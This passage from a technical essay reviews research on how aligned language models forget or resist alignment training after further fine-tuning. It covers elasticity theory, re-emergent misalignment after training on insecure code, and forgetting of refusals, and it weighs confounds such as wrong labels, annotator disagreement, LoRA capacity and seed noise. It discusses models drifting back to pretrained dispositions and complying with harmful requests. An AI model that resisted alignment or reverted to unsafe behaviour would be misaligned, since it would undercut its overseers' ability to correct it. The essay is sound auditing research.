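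Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal compressor spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a token to which the model gives probability $p$, so a token with a probability of 0.25 costs two bits and one with a probability of 0.5 costs one. The average cost per token is therefore the ordinary loss in different units. To make the problem tractable, Ji and colleagues arrange a dataset's texts as a tree of binary tokens, keep only the top levels, and assume that larger models can capture more levels. The compression rate $\gamma^{D_i}$ of dataset $D_i$ is its compressed length divided by its original length, and the normalised rate is

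$$\gamma^{D_i/D}=\log M-\gamma^{D_i}$$

where $M$ is the number of leaves in the shortened tree.

The main theorem involves a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a much smaller one $D_2$ (alignment) and a smaller one still, $D_3$ (later fine-tuning). Let $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$. As the amount of later data grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma^{D_2/D}}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma^{D_1/D}}{dl}\right)$$

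where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, in which the weaker spring stretches more.

The proof assumes that the probabilities in every dataset's tree follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common continuations and many rare ones, and that the distribution has the same parameters for every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as the theory's main limitation. It has at least two others. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training, which affects forgetting. Ji and colleagues also interpret a higher normalised rate as worse compression, although by the definition above it means better compression. The theorem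 therefore supports a claim about the relative size of the two changes better than it supports the claim that alignment is what suffers.

To test whether models resist alignment training, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny. One comparison for Llama 2 7B on safety data was 0.273 against 0.281, and the closest of all was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could occur without resistance if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, because varied text has a higher minimum loss.

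Ji and colleagues tested rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models, among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining, among TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall to the model's distance from its pretrained distribution, and the slowdown to the model getting close to that distribution.

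### A control for the pull of pretraining

The theorem doesn't depend on what the alignment data teaches. If its statistical assumptions held for both, a model would forget a thousand recipes as easily as a thousand refusals. So even if the theory is right, forgetting alignment examples faster than pretraining text doesn't show that a model had a disposition against them.

The rebound experiments don't settle this either, because the second dataset taught the opposite of the first. A score could fall because the model was returning to its pretrained behavior or because it was learning the new examples. Ji and colleagues also ran the film-review experiment in reverse, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and found the same pattern. This would fit a return to a pretrained model that lies between the two extremes, but it would also fit new training overwriting a small amount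 of earlier training, whatever the model was like before.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat alignment as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning data as the second, and they attribute the loss of safety to ordinary catastrophic forgetting. When the customer's data contains harmful examples, they add a second cause, direct conflict with what the model learned before. They tested standard remedies for forgetting on three tasks and three model families, and these consistently produced safer models than ordinary fine-tuning. These results don't rule out a pull towards pretraining, since the same remedies would probably counteract that too.

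A better control would be to train two models with opposite pretrained dispositions on the same alignment examples until both fit them equally well, then train both on the same neutral data. Dataset size, response length and topic would be the same for both models, so they could not explain a difference in forgetting. If the model whose disposition opposed an example forgot it faster than the other model did, that would be good evidence of a pull back toward the pretrained disposition.

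Tice and colleagues came fairly close to testing whether later training returns aligned models to their pretrained tendencies. They pretrained four models on different text about AI, and the models did not drift back after further harmless training. This is some evidence against a strong pull toward pretrained tendencies in models of that size, although few of the alignment examples may have opposed those tendencies.

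Later training can also make a model forget some of its pretraining text, rather than simply restoring what it learned in pretraining. Jin and Ren (2024) found this in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* when they fine-tuned several pretrained models on new tasks. The result is consistent with elasticity as long as pretraining text is forgotten much less than alignment data. Testing that would require measuring how much of each is forgotten in the same run.

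### Re-emergent misalignment

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) examines a more dramatic case, the emergent misalignment that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. Giordani uses losses and gradients to argue that this fine-tuning wears away earlier alignment and lets the base model's behaviour return. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and a copy of the instruction-tuned model further trained on insecure code.

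In one experiment, Giordani used two datasets with identical answers. In the first, users asked for ordinary code and got code with security flaws. In the second, they asked for the flaws, for example to test a security scanner. Earlier work had found that only the first dataset caused broad misalignment. For 6,000 examples from each, Giordani listed the instruction-tuned model's loss on each of the first 64 answer tokens, then compared every pair of lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. Lists from the same dataset were similar, while lists from different datasets were unrelated or opposed. Gradients from the final attention projection's weights, computed for 400 examples from each dataset, showed the same division.

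Giordani interprets this as a sign that the two datasets push the model in different and possibly opposing directions. But the comparison first subtracts the average gradient over both datasets, which makes opposition almost inevitable. For example, if the typical gradient is (10, 1) in one dataset and (10, −1) in the other, the two point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The analysis can therefore detect a consistent difference between the datasets, but it exaggerates how much they disagree.

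The difference may also arise because prompts in the second dataset warn that the code will contain vulnerabilities, which should make the insecure tokens easier to predict regardless of how the model interprets the user's intentions. Giordani argues in the main text that the datasets are similar enough to rule out superficial causes, but concedes in an appendix that structural differences between them could explain the result.

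Another appendix has evidence more useful to an auditor. Giordani calculated the average log-probability of the whole answer under each model, for 400 answers from each of nine datasets. The table gives four of the nine datasets.

| Answers | Base | Instruction-tuned | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless) | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| TruthfulQA (harmless) | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
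| Toxic requests, with compliance | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| Insecure code | −49.7 | −105.4 | −18.3 |

Instruction tuning had made all these answers less likely, and training on insecure code made them all more likely again. The harmless answers moved at least as far as the toxic ones, so the change in the toxic answers alone could be mistaken for the return of a harmful disposition. The change was 110% of the gap between the instruction-tuned and base models for the toxic answers and 147% for the Alpaca answers. Giordani acknowledges finding no significant difference between the aligned and misaligned datasets. On eight of the nine datasets, the answers also became more likely than they were under the base model, which we would not expect if the model were simply returning to its base behavior.

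Giordani's strongest evidence comes from the model's internal activations. The insecure-code model's activations stayed close to the instruction-tuned model's in early layers and drifted towards the base model's from about layer 30, as measured along the direction that separates those two models. But this happened on harmless text too, so it may reflect the loss of instruction tuning in general. An auditor who tracks losses on alignment examples after further training would need to track harmless examples as well, to tell whether the model is returning to its pretrained tendencies specifically on the alignment examples or in general.

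### Which alignment examples a model forgets

The closest thing to a forgetting record for individual alignment examples comes from Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*. They aligned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 safe answers to potentially harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on other tasks and repeatedly checked its answers to the original prompts. For each example $i$ they calculated

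$$\mathrm{ForgotNum}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\!\left(\mathrm{HS}_i^t>\mathrm{HS}_i^0\right)$$

where $\mathrm{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the answer is harmful at check $t$ and 0 otherwise. This differs slightly from counting forgetting events. If an answer starts out safe and is then harmful, harmful, safe and harmful, ForgotNum is 3, but there are only two changes from safe to harmful.

When the later task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the model forgot about twice as many alignment examples with 10% or 20% harmful data in the new training set as with none. It forgot many of the same examples at all three levels. The forgotten examples also overlapped substantially across film reviews, school mathematics and news classification, each mixed with different harmful data. So a stable group of examples seems to be fragile.

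Chen, Han and colleagues explain the fragility without referring to pretrained dispositions. The forgotten examples often came from under-represented parts of the alignment data, and their loss rose more when the researchers slightly changed the model's weights. Maini and colleagues found the reverse in their second-split experiments, where the network retained rare images. A likely reason is that the harmful data in Chen, Han and colleagues' study worked against refusals of every kind, while nothing in Maini and colleagues' second split worked against the rare images. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also suggests that coverage matters, since it found that refusals and a variety of safety topics were most important when choosing examples to mix into later training.

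The researchers then changed the alignment stage to concentrate on whichever group of examples, fragile or robust, the model was doing worse on, while also training the model to withstand small changes to its weights. After later training on film reviews with 10% harmful data, the model gave harmful answers to 20.0% of new harmful prompts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary alignment. Without the division into groups, the rate was 26.4%, so the division accounted for about half of the improvement.

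The groups found with Llama also seemed to help Qwen 2.5 7B, which gave harmful answers 22.1% of the time instead of 33.1%. If fragility carries over between models, it probably depends more on the alignment data than on a particular model's dispositions, unless both models acquired the same ones. But the Qwen experiment had no comparison without groups, so the rest of the method could account for some of the improvement.

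### Predicting what a model will forget

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict which examples a model would forget without testing it on all of them. They used three language models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters and 100 examples from each of 36 tasks that the models had already learned. They corrected one new mistake at a time, usually with 30 training steps, and found that between 1% and 10% of the old answers changed from right to wrong.

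Correcting a model on one example can make it forget an unrelated one. In one case, correcting a model's answer to a multiple-choice question about research methods made it say that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were not duplicates. Before the correction, the model's score for the token "duplicates" was −2.23 and its score for "not" was −2.30, so the right answer led by only 0.07. The correction lowered both tokens' scores by more than 3 on the research question, where neither had any chance of being chosen. On the weight-loss question, a small part of that change lowered "duplicates" by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26, which was enough to reverse their order. The two examples did not conflict; the model lost the right answer because it had barely preferred it.

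The simplest predictor flagged any example that the model had often forgotten in earlier corrections. A more elaborate predictor also compared the old example with the new one. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Model and type of update | Forgetting history only | History and comparison with the new example |
|---|---|---|
| BART0, 400M, all weights | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5, 780M, all weights | 48.4 | 51.5 |
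| FLAN-T5, 780M, LoRA | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5, 3B, LoRA | 41.4 | 43.0 |

Except in the smallest model, the comparison added little to predictions based on the example's own history. The predictions still helped reduce forgetting. When Jin and Ren corrected a series of mistakes in BART0, its accuracy on old examples fell by 9.3%. Mixing in random old examples reduced the fall to 5.8%, and mixing in those that the better predictor had flagged as likely to be forgotten reduced it to 1.6%.

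Their follow-up, the study that found forgetting of pretraining text, was much larger. They fine-tuned OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on 85 tasks separately and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 passages from the pretraining data. This gave a table with a row for each task and a column for each passage. They then tested how well a very simple formula could reproduce it:

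$$z_{ij}\approx\alpha_i\beta_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the rise in loss on passage $j$ after training on task $i$, $\alpha_i$ is how much forgetting task $i$ causes overall, and $\beta_j$ is how easily the model forgets passage $j$. The predicted rise is $\alpha_i\beta_j$. If two tasks have $\alpha$ values of 1 and 3 and two passages have $\beta$ values of 0.02 and 0.10, the predicted rises are 0.02 and 0.10 after the first task and 0.06 and 0.30 after the second, so the second passage has the larger predicted rise after either task.

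This formula explained more than half of the variation, and adding two more terms of the same kind raised the figure to at least 69%. Common measures of similarity between the task and the passage, including gradient similarity, correlated with forgetting at below 0.1. So it would be hard to guess from an example's content what kind of later training would make a model forget it.

For the instruction-tuned OLMo 7B, Jin and Ren also predicted which correct answers would become wrong. After checking 30 examples for each new task, their F1 score was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. On less familiar kinds of tasks, the best score was 44.1. The patterns were more complicated in newer and more capable models, so a ranking based on a few trial runs may be less reliable for the models that auditors care about most.

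### What a forgetting audit would add

The record from the original run shows how well the model fitted each alignment example. To test how firmly the model learned them, an auditor would train copies of the finished model on several unrelated datasets and repeatedly measure the loss on the alignment examples during that training. This forgetting audit is practical even when alignment training lasts only one epoch and the original record contains no forgetting events.

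The two kinds of record partly overlap. The model got the weight-loss question right by such a narrow margin that the question's loss would already have looked high. But Chen, Han and colleagues found that examples the model had learned could differ in how much their loss rose when the model's weights changed, a difference that the loss at the end of training does not show. The audit would be most informative about examples with similar final losses, because some of them may be much easier to undo than others.

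However, the records for individual examples may not be very independent. In another experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept 500 prompts from a safety dataset and penalised the model during later training for changing its outputs on them. Llama then complied with 4.9% of the harmful test requests, compared with 38.3% after the same three sequences of tasks without the penalty. Since preserving the model's behaviour on a few hundred prompts also preserved it on others, much of what fades seems to be a general tendency to refuse. An auditor who sees hundreds of refusal examples fail together might therefore have found only one weakness.

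Forgotten behaviour may also be easy to restore. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that changed the assistant's identity raised the success rate of harmful requests to 99.8%. Freezing the bottom six layers during this training reduced the rate to 1.15%. In sample conversations, the model trained without frozen layers gave safe answers again after training on ten safety examples. The short round of SFT suggested for never-fitted prompts would therefore also help after a forgetting test, by separating alignment examples the model has lost from those it can quickly recover.

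## Other reasons an example can have a high loss

An example that a model fits slowly or forgets quickly may conflict with a pretrained disposition, but it may also have a wrong label or odd wording, or its loss may have been measured noisily. The loss record can look much the same in each case, so an auditor usually needs evidence from outside it to tell the causes apart, such as more human judgments, a rewritten example or another training run.

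### Wrong labels and rare cases

Suppose a preference dataset rewards a refusal when a user asks how to kill a Python process. The user only wants to close a program, so the label is a mistake. The example's loss could stay high because many other examples train the model to answer programming questions. A researcher can check the label by showing the prompt and both replies to several people who can't see the original label. If nearly all prefer the helpful reply, the label is the problem. Swapping labels, as Gao and colleagues did with their hardest pairs, tests a whole group at once but doesn't identify individual mistakes.

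Second-split forgetting can narrow down which examples to recheck. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on half of a set of sentences from film reviews, then on the other half. The ten quickly forgotten sentences they list all had wrong labels. For example, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" was labelled negative. But a model might also quickly forget a correctly labelled example that opposed its dispositions, so someone still has to read the examples the method flags.

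An example may also have a high loss because it is rare, such as the only refusal in an alignment dataset of a request to poison a neighbour's beehives. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a shortage of data on unusual cases is a bigger obstacle to accurate models than noise in the labels. Whether an example is rare or mislabelled affects what developers should do next, because extra training can help with a rare example but does harm if the label is wrong. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (2021) found that methods that concentrate training on high-loss examples work less well when the data is noisy.

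D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tested a way to separate unusual examples from mislabelled ones. They built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the images were unusual and another 20% had shuffled labels. By the end of ordinary training, the network gave similarly low probabilities to the labels of both groups. The researchers then trained it again, and from the fourth epoch they randomly flipped and cropped the 20% of images whose labels had the lowest probabilities. This helped the network learn the unusual images, but the mislabelled ones still ranked near the bottom by label probability.

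For the beehive refusal, an auditor could write several dozen similar requests with refusals, train a copy of the model on them and measure its loss on the original example. If the loss falls, the label was probably consistent with the other labels and the model just needed more examples. That doesn't rule out a conflict, since more demonstrations can overcome a contrary disposition, as they did in the charter experiment. The auditor would learn more by comparing the refusals with helpful replies to equally rare requests, such as how to move a beehive. If the model learns the helpful replies easily and the refusals slowly, rarity alone can't explain the difference.

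### Missing skills and unfamiliar wording

A demonstration might teach the model to correct a user who insists that 17 × 24 is 418. The model may give the correction a low probability because it tends to agree with users, or because it can't do the multiplication. To find out, the auditor can ask for the product without mentioning the user's answer. If the model replies 408, it can do the multiplication, and a tendency to agree becomes the more likely explanation. Comparing models of different sizes, as Gao and colleagues did, is a less direct test because larger models may also have different tendencies.

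Unusual wording can raise the loss even when the model already tends to make the same decision. For example, a model that normally refuses in plain English would assign a low probability to most of the words in a refusal written like a legal notice, in which the assistant "regretfully declines to accede to the foregoing request". To check for this, the auditor can rewrite the refusal in the model's usual style and measure the loss again. The loss on individual tokens should also help separate the two causes. A conflict over whether to refuse should raise the loss mainly on the first few tokens, which establish that the reply is a refusal, while an unfamiliar style should raise it throughout the reply.

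In preference training, an example may also have a high loss because its two replies differ in length. A long, caring reply to a worried user may look hard to learn when the rejected reply is only two words. To check for this, the auditor should compare the pair with others that have similar reply lengths, or shorten the long reply without changing its advice.

### Examples on which people disagree

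When people disagree about how a model should respond, there may be no correct label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and distinguishes random variation from systematic differences. For example, two groups of raters with different views on privacy might systematically disagree about the same refusals.

Such disagreements are common in alignment data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) studied two datasets in which at least three people rated each pair of responses. Leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences, it found diverging preferences in 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. In samples of the disagreements classified by hand, the most common cause was how long or detailed a response should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the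 HelpSteer2 sample. In the MultiPref sample, 20% involved two different ways of refusing and 5% involved a refusal and an answer.

One of those prompts asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused, and the other called it a fascinating question and began to answer. If a slim majority preferred the refusal and the dataset recorded only that result, the example could have a high loss without being a mistake or revealing a dangerous disposition.

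Collecting more votes on a pair of responses can test whether people disagree about it. An ordinary reward model is a poor substitute, because Zhang and colleagues found that such models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. They had more success detecting disagreement with reward models that predict a range of possible scores.

Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, measured how disagreement affects an example's loss trajectory. The experiments used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. An item has two sentences, and the annotators decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from SNLI and from MNLI, a similar dataset with text from more varied sources. Steele measured disagreement by entropy:

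$$H_i=-\sum_{c=1}^{3}p_{i,c}\ln p_{i,c}$$

Here $p_{i,c}$ is the share of annotators who gave item $i$ the label $c$. The entropy is 0.39 nats if the votes split 90, 5 and 5, and 0.86 if they split 50, 45 and 5. Steele called items below 0.4 "clean" and items at 0.7 or above "contested". An alignment dataset would need a different threshold for choices with only two options, such as whether to refuse, because even a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.693.

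Steele trained each model for five epochs on about 1,200 ChaosNLI items and 20,000 ordinary ones, using the majority's label as the target. Steele recorded the loss of each ChaosNLI item at 39 checkpoints and averaged those losses to measure how slowly the model learned the item. The experiments covered 25 combinations of model, dataset and training method, including six models with 66 million to 3 billion parameters. The correlation between entropy and average loss was positive in all 25, ranging from 0.06 to 0.43, and was statistically significant in 21 after correction for multiple tests. Controlling for sentence length made almost no difference, changing one correlation from 0.304 to 0.303.

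Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so an auditor couldn't use loss to identify the items people disagree about. When Steele placed the items on a data map, only 33% of the contested ones fell in the hard-to-learn region. Entropy also added almost nothing to predictions of average loss based on the model's confidence in the right label, which is unsurprising because average loss and confidence are nearly interchangeable. Entropy can still help explain a high loss, and the auditor can calculate it before training begins.

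The direction in which the loss changed was more surprising. The table shows the average change in loss on SNLI items from the first checkpoint to the last, by LoRA rank (the size of the added matrices). A positive number means the model fitted the items less well at the end.

| Model | Training | Contested items | Clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | LoRA, rank 4 | +0.170 | −0.586 |
| RoBERTa | LoRA, rank 16 | +0.161 | −0.675 |
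| RoBERTa | All weights | −0.751 | −1.054 |
| BERT | LoRA, rank 4 | +0.076 | −0.135 |
| BERT | LoRA, rank 16 | +0.161 | −0.285 |
| BERT | All weights | −0.711 | −1.016 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LoRA, rank 4 | +0.098 | −0.467 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LoRA, rank 16 | +0.131 | −0.553 |

For RoBERTa, the rise of 0.170 nats means the typical probability of the majority's label fell by about 16%. Training all the weights on the same data more than doubled that probability. Steele didn't train all the weights of the Qwen models, so the contrast is known only for the smaller models.

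This matters for alignment because many of the examples an auditor cares about involve values people disagree about, such as privacy, political violence or how far to respect a user's choices. With LoRA, the loss on those examples might rise during training even if the model had no disposition against the target behaviour. An auditor could easily mistake this rise for resistance, and the false alarms would be most common on the topics where a real conflict might matter most.

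Training on everyone's votes may not solve the problem. When Steele trained RoBERTa to match the full distribution of 100 votes, the loss on contested items still rose by 0.176. But Steele's annotators disagreed about the meaning of sentences, not about what an assistant should do, and the result could differ for examples that divide people over values.

### Limited adapter capacity

Steele attributes the rising loss to the small number of changes that LoRA can make. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds

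$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank, α is a scaling constant, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust 589,824 numbers. LoRA at rank 4 has only 6,144 to adjust, about 1% as many. An adapter with so little capacity might learn to refuse questions about explosives but fail to learn an exception for questions about mining history.

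Repeating the training at a higher rank or with all the weights tests whether limited capacity causes the high loss. If it does, the difficult examples should become easier to fit. But in Steele's results, moving from rank 4 to rank 16 increased the rise on contested items for five of the six models on SNLI and all three models tested on MNLI, which is hard to explain by capacity alone.

The learning rate may be a better explanation. Steele used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* advises that LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times as high. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best rate can also depend on the rank, the starting values and the scaling factor. The LoRA models may therefore have been undertrained. RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out ChaosNLI items was 54% to 60% with LoRA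 at rank 4 and 67% to 69% with full fine-tuning. BERT with LoRA at rank 1 scored 33%, no better than guessing.

Steele also added LoRA only to the models' attention layers, which Thinking Machines reports works less well than adding it to all the weight matrices, even with the same number of trainable parameters. A better-tuned LoRA run might therefore eventually fit the contested items. An auditor who wants to test capacity should first tune each method separately. Even then, an improvement after full fine-tuning wouldn't rule out a conflict, because training all the weights may also overcome a pretrained disposition more effectively.

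Capacity seems less likely to explain failures in reinforcement learning, where Thinking Machines reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, even at small ranks.

### Competition with other examples

An example may have a high loss because it conflicts with other training examples, rather than with the model's pretrained tendencies. For instance, an alignment dataset might teach a model both to comfort distressed users and to correct false beliefs bluntly. Even if the model can do either, each update towards bluntness could make the comforting replies less likely, which would raise their loss.

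Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found a general form of this competition during pretraining. They trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and saw progress slow abruptly after roughly 5,000 steps. They attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which training can't lower the loss on some tokens without raising it on others. To measure how much the changes cancel out, they calculated

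$$D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i|\Delta\ell_i|}$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints. If four tokens change by −0.5, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.3, the total change is −0.1, while the sizes of the changes add up to 1.5. $D$ is therefore 0.93, and the average loss barely falls even though every token's loss has changed a lot.

During the slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, loss increases on some tokens cancel about 90% of the total decrease on the others. This increased cancellation reduced progress by a factor of ten. The average size of the individual changes also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5, but this reduced progress by a factor of only 1.5. Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown.

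A rising loss on one example can therefore be an ordinary side effect of training on others. However, Mircea and colleagues studied tokens in pretraining text, and examples in a small alignment dataset with a consistent purpose may compete much less. An auditor could test for competition by training two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one on the full dataset and one without the suspected competitors. If the comforting replies become easy to learn without the blunt corrections, competition was probably the main cause.

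Checking whether gradients point in opposite directions is quicker but may mislead. Steele found that under LoRA, the average gradients for clean and contested items pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, yet the loss on contested items rose. With full fine-tuning, the similarity dropped to about 0.25, but both groups improved. Steele ran this check with only one model and one random seed.

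### Noise between training runs

Sometimes an example is near the top of the list just because of the random seed. A refusal might be among the slowest 1% to be learned in one run and close to average in the next. Most of the other tests aren't worth doing until the auditor knows that the high loss repeats across seeds.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) estimated how much of a difficulty score is noise of this kind. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, using eight seeds for each, and scored all 50,000 training images in each dataset. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between examples. For EL2N, the prediction-error score described earlier, a single run had a reliability of 0.58 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10, so noise between seeds made up 42% and 45% of the variance. Variability during training, the horizontal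 axis of a data map, was more reliable, at 0.84 and 0.79.

Averaging several runs helps because the stable differences remain while the noise partly cancels out. With $K$ runs, the noise variance is divided by $K$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_K=\frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

For four runs and a single-run reliability of 0.58, this is

$$\rho_4=\frac{4\times0.58}{1+3\times0.58}=\frac{2.32}{2.74}\approx0.85$$

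Noise would then make up about 15% of the variance instead of 42%. Seven runs would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.90.

The examples that an auditor would read first may have the least certain scores, which these averages can hide. On CIFAR-10, images with higher EL2N scores tended to have scores that varied more between seeds, with a correlation of 0.74. Agreement between two scores from the same run isn't strong confirmation, because chance effects in training could push both in the same direction. On CIFAR-100, the errors in the EL2N and variability scores had a correlation of 0.28 when both came from the same seed.

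Alignment runs may be less noisy because they usually start from the same pretrained weights, and Gao and colleagues found that models learned preference pairs in a similar order each time. Reinforcement learning adds the sampling noise that made some "unlearnable" labels unreliable. Averaging removes only the errors that change from run to run, so it can't remove the effect of a wrong label, which is the same in all four runs.

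Steele also cites Mandal's *When is dataset cartography ineffective?* (2025) as evidence that measures from data maps become unreliable under some conditions. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Mandal trained a small language model separately on the easy, ambiguous and hard thirds of SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage. The resulting models had F1 scores of 80.3 to 81.6 on ordinary test questions, compared with 82.7 for a model trained on a random third.

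Mandal then tested the models on two sets of passages with a misleading sentence added. The model trained on hard examples scored 56.6 on one set and 65.5 on the other, while the model trained on a random third scored 55.1 and 66.0. Mandal suggests that SQuAD's misleading patterns are subtler than SNLI's and that its examples vary more in how models learn them, which makes the three groups less distinct. In this experiment, data maps didn't help choose training data for the task. Mandal trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't show how repeatable the maps' measurements are.

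### A refusal with several causes

The hardest cases have more than one cause. Suppose someone asks how to read the private messages of their father, who has dementia, to find out whether a fraudster is contacting him. In the demonstration, the assistant refuses and suggests speaking to the father and his bank. Some people would agree that his privacy comes first, while others would think the refusal leaves him in danger. Suppose also that the dataset has few similar requests, and that the base model tends to give instructions, perhaps because its pretraining text included many guides to monitoring phones. The example is then contested, rare and in conflict with a pretrained disposition.

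The auditor can measure the disagreement without using the model by asking 100 people which reply they prefer. If 55 choose the refusal, the example is contested, and more careful labelling won't change that.

To separate the disposition from rarity, the auditor could write 50 similar requests, each with a refusal and a helpful reply of about the same length and style, then fine-tune one copy of the model on the refusals and another on the helpful replies. Such requests would be equally rare in both copies' earlier training data, and a 55–45 split gives neither reply much of an advantage. If, before fine-tuning, the refusals to many of the requests had a much higher loss than the helpful replies, a disposition towards helping would explain this better than rarity or disagreement would.

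The starting loss is more reliable evidence here than the speed of learning, because Im and Li's aligned models learned reversed preferences faster than the original models did. The comparison should also use SFT rather than DPO, because every DPO pair starts at the same loss.

An auditor could also compare an example with others whose high loss has a known cause. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, built sets of mislabelled, unusual and out-of-distribution examples, then compared the loss trajectories of other examples with those of each set. For refusals, an auditor could add a set of examples that oppose a disposition deliberately trained into the model. But the refusal about the father's messages might resemble several sets at once, and the closest match wouldn't rule out the other causes.

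These tests can't measure how much each cause contributes to the loss. Training on more requests like this one would make the example less rare and could also weaken the disposition. Disagreement and disposition may also share an origin, because the pretraining text probably contained arguments for both privacy and intervention. The auditor might establish that the model favours helping but still not know whether it dangerously disregards privacy or has learned one side of an ordinary human disagreement.

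## Low loss without the intended disposition

A low loss on an alignment example means only that the model gives the target text a high probability after that prompt. Models can do this in different ways, which can lead to very different behaviour on other prompts. An auditor who reads only the high-loss examples can therefore miss conflicts in the rest.

### Similar losses, different rule-breaking

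In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026), small models learned an artificial language with known rules. Each sentence briefly describes a person by details such as a name, a job and a pet. Five rules restrict which details can go together. For example, anyone named Alice must be a builder, and anyone with a pet crane must be a doctor. When two rules clash, as they do for an Alice with a crane, one takes priority.

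The researchers pretrained two groups of 20 models for 800 epochs on sentences, some of which broke a rule. The share of rule-breaking sentences stayed at 40% for one group and rose from 5% to 80%, with an average of 40%, for the other. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups for 200 epochs on sentences that broke no rules. All the models therefore started fine-tuning with a pretrained tendency that the new data opposed.

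The two groups had similar loss curves during fine-tuning. When each model in both groups wrote 500 sentences freely, almost none broke a rule.

Bruijns and colleagues then used 250 prompts that were not in the training data, 50 for each rule. Each prompt met the condition of one rule and stopped just before the detail that the rule governed, which the model had to supply. For example, a prompt might name Alice and end just before her job. At the end of pretraining, the two groups assigned about the same probability to rule-breaking completions. After fine-tuning, the group whose share had stayed at 40% assigned them a significantly higher probability than the group whose share had risen.

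Testing the models just before fine-tuning wouldn't have predicted this. In another group, the share of rule-breaking sentences fell from 80% to 5% during pretraining. These models followed the rules better than the rising group at the end of pretraining, but worse after fine-tuning. By then they did about as badly as models whose share had stayed at 80% throughout pretraining.

One likely reason free writing hid the difference is that fine-tuning repeated the same 800 sentences many times, so the models could write familiar combinations of details. The targeted prompts required the models to apply a rule to a new combination. The models also differed internally. When the researchers stopped the last token of a prompt from drawing on the condition (such as the name Alice) in the first layer, rule-breaking rose more in the group with the rising share, so those models apparently relied more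 on checking the condition there.

This is fairly direct evidence against the third premise, though the models had only four layers and the rules were arbitrary. The reported losses are also averages over whole sentences, and most words in a sentence aren't subject to any rule. An auditor who recorded the loss separately for the words the rules govern might have seen a difference between the two groups.

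### Two solutions that fit the same examples

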